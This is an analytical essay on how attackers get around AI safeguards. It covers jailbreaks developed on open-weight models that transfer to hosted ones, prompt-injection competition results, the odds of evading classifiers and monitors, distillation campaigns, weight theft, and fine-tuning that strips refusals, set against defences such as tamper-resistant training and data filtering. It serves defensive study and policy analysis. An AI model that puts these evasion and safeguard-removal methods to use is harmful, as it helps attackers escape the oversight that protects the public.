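An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration on chatbots. The researchers used the gradients of open-weight Vicuna models to compute strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made the models comply. The strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers didn't have. They worked best on OpenAI's models, possibly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

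Results from 2026 vary widely. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then sent the 40 attacks whose answers were most harmful, unchanged, to five hosted models. An attack counted as a success if the answer gave complete or nearly complete harmful instructions.

| Hosted model | Attacks that worked, out of 40 | Success rate |
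|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15% |

A language model graded the answers, and no person checked its grades. If only the top grade counts, the rates fall to 17.5–27.5% for the OpenAI and Google models and to 7.5% or less for Claude.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), attack images built on an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters had almost no success against hosted models. The images raised the share of harmful answers from GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the images than without them. The researchers attribute this to the difference in size, estimating that the hosted models are at least ten times larger than the one used to build the images.

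The largest set of evidence comes from a public prompt injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, they worked 25% to 64% of the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

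The team also published 95 of the 276 attacks on Qwen in its full collection. These 95 had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. The team left out attacks that did transfer, so the published set isn't evidence that attacks on open-weight models never transfer.

### What makes transfer likelier

An attack is more likely to transfer if the model it was developed on is hard to break. *ContextualJailbreak* reports this pattern among open-weight models. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked about 70% of the time on two much smaller models, while attacks developed on one of those, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked on gpt-oss-120b only 2% of the time. Weak models can be broken with simple tricks that strong models have been trained to resist. So a developer that publishes an open-weight model with good refusal training may also help attackers develop attacks that transfer to other models.

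Attacks transfer better between similar models, too. Attacks from gpt-oss-20b worked on the larger gpt-oss model 24% of the time, compared with 6% for attacks from Llama 3.1 70B, which is bigger than gpt-oss-20b but comes from another developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) also reports better transfer when the researchers matched each hosted model with a plausible open-weight substitute, such as one from the same developer, than when they paired models at random.

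Models from many developers share some weaknesses. In Gray Swan's competition, one group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so the competition may overstate how easily attacks transfer.

An attacker who practises on open-weight models therefore has a good chance against a moderately robust hosted model but a poor chance against the most robust ones. However, an attacker needs only one attack to work, and Dziemian and colleagues tested models from 2025.

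### Classifiers the attacker has never seen

Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off their separate filters so that the tests would cover only the models. On a live service with safety classifiers, a transferred attack also has to get past the classifiers, which the attacker can't download or practise against in private. Anthropic's latest design is especially hard to reproduce because part of it uses the guarded model's internal activations, which differ from those of an open-weight model.

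If an attack beats the model with probability m and the classifier with probability s, and the two are independent, it works with probability

t = m · s.

An attack with a 70% chance against the model and a 5% chance against an unfamiliar classifier works 3.5% of the time. The attacker then has to try many attacks on the hosted service, where a monitor can notice them. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability p, the chance that it catches the attacker by the first success is

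P(caught) = p / (p + t − p·t).

The table uses the earlier value of 5% for p and assumes that the attacker has a large supply of different attacks.

| Chance that each attack works | Average attempts until one works | Chance of being caught by then |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 7% |
| 16% | 6 | 25% |
| 3.5% | 29 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | 84% |

The classifier in this example raises the chance of catching the attacker from 7% to 60%, even though the monitor is no better at recognizing any single attempt. In practice the gain could be larger, because a request that the classifier blocks is easy to flag. But it could be smaller if a disguise that gets past the model also tends to get past the classifier. Operators use their strictest classifiers on only a few subjects, such as biological weapons, so in other areas a transferred attack may face only the model's refusal training.

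### Training an imitation on the answers

An attacker can also train a substitute on the target's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. People who distill a model without permission mostly want to build a competing product rather than find a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

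| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. A single request to act as a data analyst looked ordinary, but Anthropic noticed when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing linked the DeepSeek accounts, and technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

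Only Anthropic can see most of this evidence, although it says other companies observed some of the same activity. The three accused companies do not appear to have responded publicly. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

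Distillation takes so many exchanges that an operator has a good chance of detecting it. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each. A monitor with a 1% chance of flagging each exchange would flag 99.9% of accounts that active. But a ban hurts a distiller less than it hurts someone searching for a jailbreak, because the distiller keeps every answer it has already received. If Anthropic had banned each account after 67 exchanges, the companies could still have collected the same data with 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At $50 per account, that would raise the cost from $1.2 million to $12 million.

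Updates can even help an attacker who is copying a model. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Distillers can also get around the operator's monitoring. Martindale reports that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than direct copying. The buyer never contacts the operator, and the original users may have had honest reasons for their questions. A flaw can also make each exchange more valuable to distillers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to another model, which could make distillation cheaper.

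### Whether safeguards survive the copying

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It reports no tests of the copies, but there are good reasons to expect this. Safety classifiers run on the operator's servers, and collecting the model's answers doesn't copy them. The original's refusals carry over only if the copier includes them in the training data, and someone who mainly wants coding ability has little reason to. The copier can add safeguards, but the original developer doesn't control them.

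Still, the original model's safeguards can limit what goes into the copy. If the hosted model refuses every question about making a nerve agent, the attacker gets no answers on that subject to train on. Refusals keep narrow dangerous knowledge out of the copy better than they keep out dual-use skills. A copy that learns to find and fix software flaws from millions of ordinary coding answers also learns much of what an intruder needs.

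It is hard to know how much ability the copies gained. Anthropic says the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement. It also uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. We can't tell from that gap alone how much of the catching up came from distillation rather than the companies' own research.

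### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the original model, with all its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, defines five security levels that are the standard way to describe a company's protection against this theft. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

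| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers, alone or in small groups, looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The newspaper relied on security reviews and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the same year, also puts leading companies at about level 3. This would be an improvement on the levels given in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier outside assessment that guessed OpenAI was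 slightly above level 2 and accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached level 2.

Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but not a determined intelligence agency. Legal threats don't deter such agencies either, so the companies have little protection against the attackers best able to use a stolen model. Level 5 is still some way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for it, appeared in May 2026.

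### Three intrusions in 2026

In April 2026, unauthorized users got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Fortune (2026) relays a report that they had been using the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks. They did not have the model's weights, so their requests still went through a system Anthropic could monitor and shut off.

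In July, the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). In October, a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

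Anthropic says the agents never reached its model weights, source code or customer conversations. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

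If Anthropic's account is right, the intrusion is weak evidence about the security of its weights, because the agents never got near them. But the intrusion does show how much an outsider can learn from less protected systems. Salary details and internal messages could help a spy decide whom to bribe or impersonate. The messages may also contain research ideas, which are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some insights can be conveyed in a brief conversation or read off a screen.

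Model weights are bulky. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the servers that hold it could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 100 days, and the company would have time to notice. This limit protects the weights only if every copy stays on such servers, and *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

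### Which levers still work

| | Practising on another model | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | An attack that may work on the hosted model | A model with some of the original's abilities | The original model |
| What the attacker still does on the service | Uses the attack | Collects the answers, unless someone sells them | Nothing |
| Control over training | Refusals and classifiers still apply | Limits which answers the copier can collect | Helps only if the model never learned the dangerous subject |
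| Sight of the traffic | Catches use and failed attempts, but not practice | Works well while the copier collects answers | None once the thief has the weights |
| Control over access | Still applies | Makes collection slower and more expensive | None |
| Power to change the system | Can make the attack useless | Can't affect a finished copy | Can't affect the stolen copy |
| Recourse to the law | Still applies | Weak against companies abroad | Weak against states |

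Practising on a substitute model weakens the operator's defences less than distillation or theft does, because the attacker still has to return to the hosted model to get an answer. With distillation, the operator loses control once the copier has collected enough of the hosted model's outputs to train a copy. A thief who has the weights and enough computers to run them can ask the model anything without the operator seeing it. Refusal training remains in the stolen model, but the thief can remove it with further training.

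The operator keeps more control if the thief's goal is to attack other people's AI agents. A thief with the weights can compute prompt injections instead of guessing, but the victims' agents run on the hosted model. The operator can still check the text those agents read, and can replace the model, which would make the stolen copy less useful for designing attacks.

A stolen or distilled copy does the most harm if it spreads. A state that steals a model has reason to keep the copy secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give rivals the same abilities. A company that distills a model usually wants customers, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can download the copy.

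## What remains when the weights are published

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with powerful enough computers can then run those models. The developer loses most of the control that the operator of a hosted model has, but keeps part of the advantage of controlling training, because the results of that training are in the weights.

### The levers after release

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what people ask it, so an attacker can send a million requests as safely as one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models or altered copies of their own model on public sites. These signs can reveal a type of misuse but rarely identify the person responsible. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization,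 and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

Developers also lose control over access because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, access rules can't apply to weights that anyone can obtain. A developer can't give the model to penetration testers while keeping it from extortionists, and a ban has no effect on someone who has a copy.

The developer can still publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it, and honest companies that have built products on the old one may be slow to switch. The developer also can't recall the model the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5, though it can keep the weights of later models private.

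The law still applies to people who use an open-weight model to commit crimes, but they are harder to identify because no operator holds a log of their prompts. A developer can also attach conditions to the weights, but to enforce them it has to find out who broke them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would identify a model's output or trace an altered copy to its source, but people who control the weights can often remove them.

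### How easily refusals come off

Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out of a model or edit them out directly, and both take little compute. OpenAI tested the training method on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on difficult science questions.

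A published summary of the talk by Davies of AISI estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies doesn't give that figure in the talk, but says that defenders have made much less progress where attackers can change the weights. The ratio probably understates the practical difference, because a jailbreak of a hosted model works only until the operator patches it, whereas an altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working. Only one person needs the skill to remove the refusals, since everyone else can download the altered copy.

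In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most damage while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Every model, including five to which researchers had added special defences, had at least one attack that raised its rating above 0.74.

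Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that trains a model on its own harmless documents may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, then publish the less safe version without noticing the change.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training assumes that nobody will train the model any further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for someone who will. In their method, called TAR, the developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge and then rehearses the attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how much knowledge comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimize

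λ₁ · average over attacks of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L_tamper is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_retain is low if the original still handles ordinary text well. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. Without L_retain, the developer could succeed by filling the weights with noise, which would keep an attacker from recovering the knowledge but make the model useless to everyone else.

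The choice of L_tamper, the loss term for tamper resistance, made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding it for making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better and hindered the simulated attacker from start to finish.

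Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method, TAR, on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. The undefended model got 70.5% right, where guessing would give 25%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, average accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best alternative defence. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

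An attacker can run many attacks and keep the best result, so an average over attacks is a poor guide to what one would achieve. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined an earlier version of Tamirisa and colleagues' work, which claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the result for the undefended model. When the weights are published, nobody sees the failed runs, which might expose an attacker on a hosted service.

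Qi and colleagues also found more damage to the model than the first tests had shown. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) later described attacks that got past TAR and a similar safeguard without retraining the model, although TAR held up better.

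According to Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows how much protection to expect. A similar rating for a model would list the kinds of tampering it survives and for how long. Unlike a burglar, who has to leave before the police arrive, someone with a copy of the weights can keep trying for months.

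### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove the relevant text from the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how robust this approach is by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

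Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a list, such as names of pathogens, and passes every document with fewer than two of them. That clears more than 90% of the documents with almost no computation. In the second stage, a small language model identifies which of the remaining documents are about the dangerous subject. The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers also tried skipping the second stage and removing every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

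The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on one type of question about the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on harmless text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

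That is a large improvement but not a large obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 an hour each. A few thousand more steps would add little to that. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. They used a ready-made research collection from a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to produce, and its contents were chosen to be fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much harder.

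Filtering fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. A novice may still want the model to explain the document or apply it to a particular problem, so filtering reduces the model's help without eliminating it.

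The experiment was also limited to models that were weak for their size, had no chatbot training, and answered multiple-choice questions instead of doing practical tasks. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It does much less against tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Cybersecurity is also difficult to filter, because a model that learns to repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filters are hard to get right for such dual-use subjects, but still considers them safer than anything developers can add after training.

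### Results from 2026

Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins.

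In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents to train a model to do worse on the subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Then, to simulate an attack, they trained each model on medical text and measured how much it needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

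| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, and suppression reduced general ability only slightly. If the trend continued to models a hundred times larger, suppression could become a serious barrier, but nobody has tested that. The largest model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the attacker undid the defence with only about 0.01% of that amount.

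Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens here, compared with 300 million for the models of O'Brien and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the wording of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. A model can probably learn how medical papers sound long before it learns what they contain. The number of tokens a safeguard survives therefore means little unless we know which test was used.

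### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can't take back a published model, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that someone finds a way to make a model dangerous after release, whether it is hosted or open-weight. The operator of a hosted model might fix the problem in a month, but an open-weight model stays exposed until it is obsolete, perhaps two years later. The expected time at risk is therefore 24 times as long for the open-weight model.

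OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025, when it was about to publish gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

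Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the role of an attacker with expert staff, data on the dangerous subjects and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to search the web and solve biology problems, and another to break into practice computer systems. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

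The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model the company had rated below High, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time.

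The hacking version barely improved. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every attempt on a set of simulated networks. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this hostile training, and OpenAI published the weights. The company was judging its own product, but its test was much stricter than the usual one, which measures how often the unmodified model refuses. The comparison with other open-weight models was also cautious in one respect, because the team didn't give those models the same training and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

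The argument is weaker about the future, because the test measured only what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025, with fairly simple tools around it. Wallace and colleagues say that better tools, more data or further pretraining on the filtered documents might achieve more, and attackers can try all of these for as long as the model is useful. The test also measured only what gpt-oss could do by itself, and researchers have since used the model to develop jailbreaks that work on hosted models.

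When OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several other biology collections. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so halving the data on a subject evidently has a very different effect from removing it.

A developer can also use the controls of a hosted service before publishing the weights. Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then offered it as a hosted model, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some developers might offer the weights only as controlled downloads for approved users. That preserves much of the benefit for researchers, but a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If 1,000 recipients each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking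 the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

### How far behind open models are

Publishing weights matters less if hosted models are much more capable, because an attacker who uses a published model then gives up much of that capability. In July 2026, the gap was small in some kinds of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after its launch.

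The gap was wider in hacking. The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest US models on two tests. In one, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser and must build a working exploit. In the other, it attacks a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

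| | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws for which it could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was still a clear advance for open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the best of them at hacking in June, had reached only step 11 on average. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

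Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who can't break those safeguards may therefore get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger hosted model. The assessment is preliminary and covers only cybersecurity, and both sides have released newer models since.

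### How much this undercuts hosted defences

An attacker who finds a hosted model too well protected can use an open-weight one instead. Suppose a hosted model earns an attacker v_h a day until the operator patches the jailbreak after T days, and the jailbreak costs C. An open-weight model earns v_o a day, after paying for computers, for all D days that the attacker stays in business. The attacker does better with the open-weight model if

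v_o · D > v_h · T − C.

The criminal group in the earlier example earned $2,000 a day from a jailbreak that cost $30,000. If the group could earn $1,000 a day with a weaker open-weight model, it would make $90,000 in 90 days without any risk of a ban. The hosted model's defences would then only halve the group's daily income. If next year's open-weight models are as good as this year's hosted ones, even that benefit will disappear.

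So hosted defences can prevent only the harm that a hosted model would add to what open-weight models already make possible. That added harm was very small for Anthropic's disputed Fable 5 jailbreak, since an open-weight model reproduced the results, but large for building browser exploits in July 2026.

Open-weight models keep improving, so much of the protection from hosted defences is a delay. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by eight months in some dangerous skill, good hosted defences keep that skill from most attackers for about eight months. In cybersecurity, defenders can spend that time using the stronger hosted model to find and repair software flaws, as the partners in Project Glasswing do. The delay is harder to use in biology because no software update protects people from a disease, but governments can stockpile medicines and improve screening of DNA orders.

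It is unclear how often banned attackers switch to models they run themselves. Honest users, the blocked engineer and Hugging Face, made two of the clearest switches described earlier. The operators linked to Alibaba stayed with Claude after a ban, but they specifically wanted its answers. The criminals whose logs Cisco Talos found had little reason to leave the hosted tools, because simple lies usually worked. Better defences would give such people more reason to switch. The hosting company would see only that they had stopped using its model, so its reports can't show how often attackers switch.

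Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models also need substantial computing power and expertise, especially for fine-tuning. Many people therefore use them through a hosting company, which sees their requests and can ban users or add safety classifiers. The host thus has most of the controls that the developer gave up. An attacker can look for a host that doesn't monitor use, or can rent hardware directly, but either option costs money and may leave a record. Sites that distribute models can also remove versions whose makers advertise that they have no safeguards, though not the copies people have already downloaded.

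### The case for publishing

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, check the developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Qi and colleagues could find the weaknesses in TAR because its developers had published the protected models. If they had offered those models only through a website, the claim of 5,000 steps might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

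Defenders also gain independence. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so confidential data stays on its premises and no provider can refuse a request during an emergency. Developers can adapt the model to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Publishing the weights also addresses the objection that a few companies decide who gets an important tool, because nobody has to apply to them. Tse and colleagues also argue that widely available models help a society protect itself, as long as its defenders adapt faster than its attackers. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Hugging Face did benefit in July.

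Supporters of openness also argue that only added risk should count. If an attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or an existing model, publishing another model with the same abilities changes little. This is a sensible rule for a single release, and OpenAI relied on it in part for gpt-oss. The rule also keeps developers from treating every chatbot that can explain basic chemistry as a danger.

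However, the result depends on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model may do nothing that the best hosted models can't and still help attackers a lot, because the hosted models come with monitoring, bans and classifiers. The fairer baseline is what an attacker can get today after the effort of getting past those defences. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

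Small additions also accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, yet the total has risen by 63%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release. Tse and colleagues propose a regular review of the overall trend, but a developer that withholds its next model after such a review cannot control what its competitors publish.
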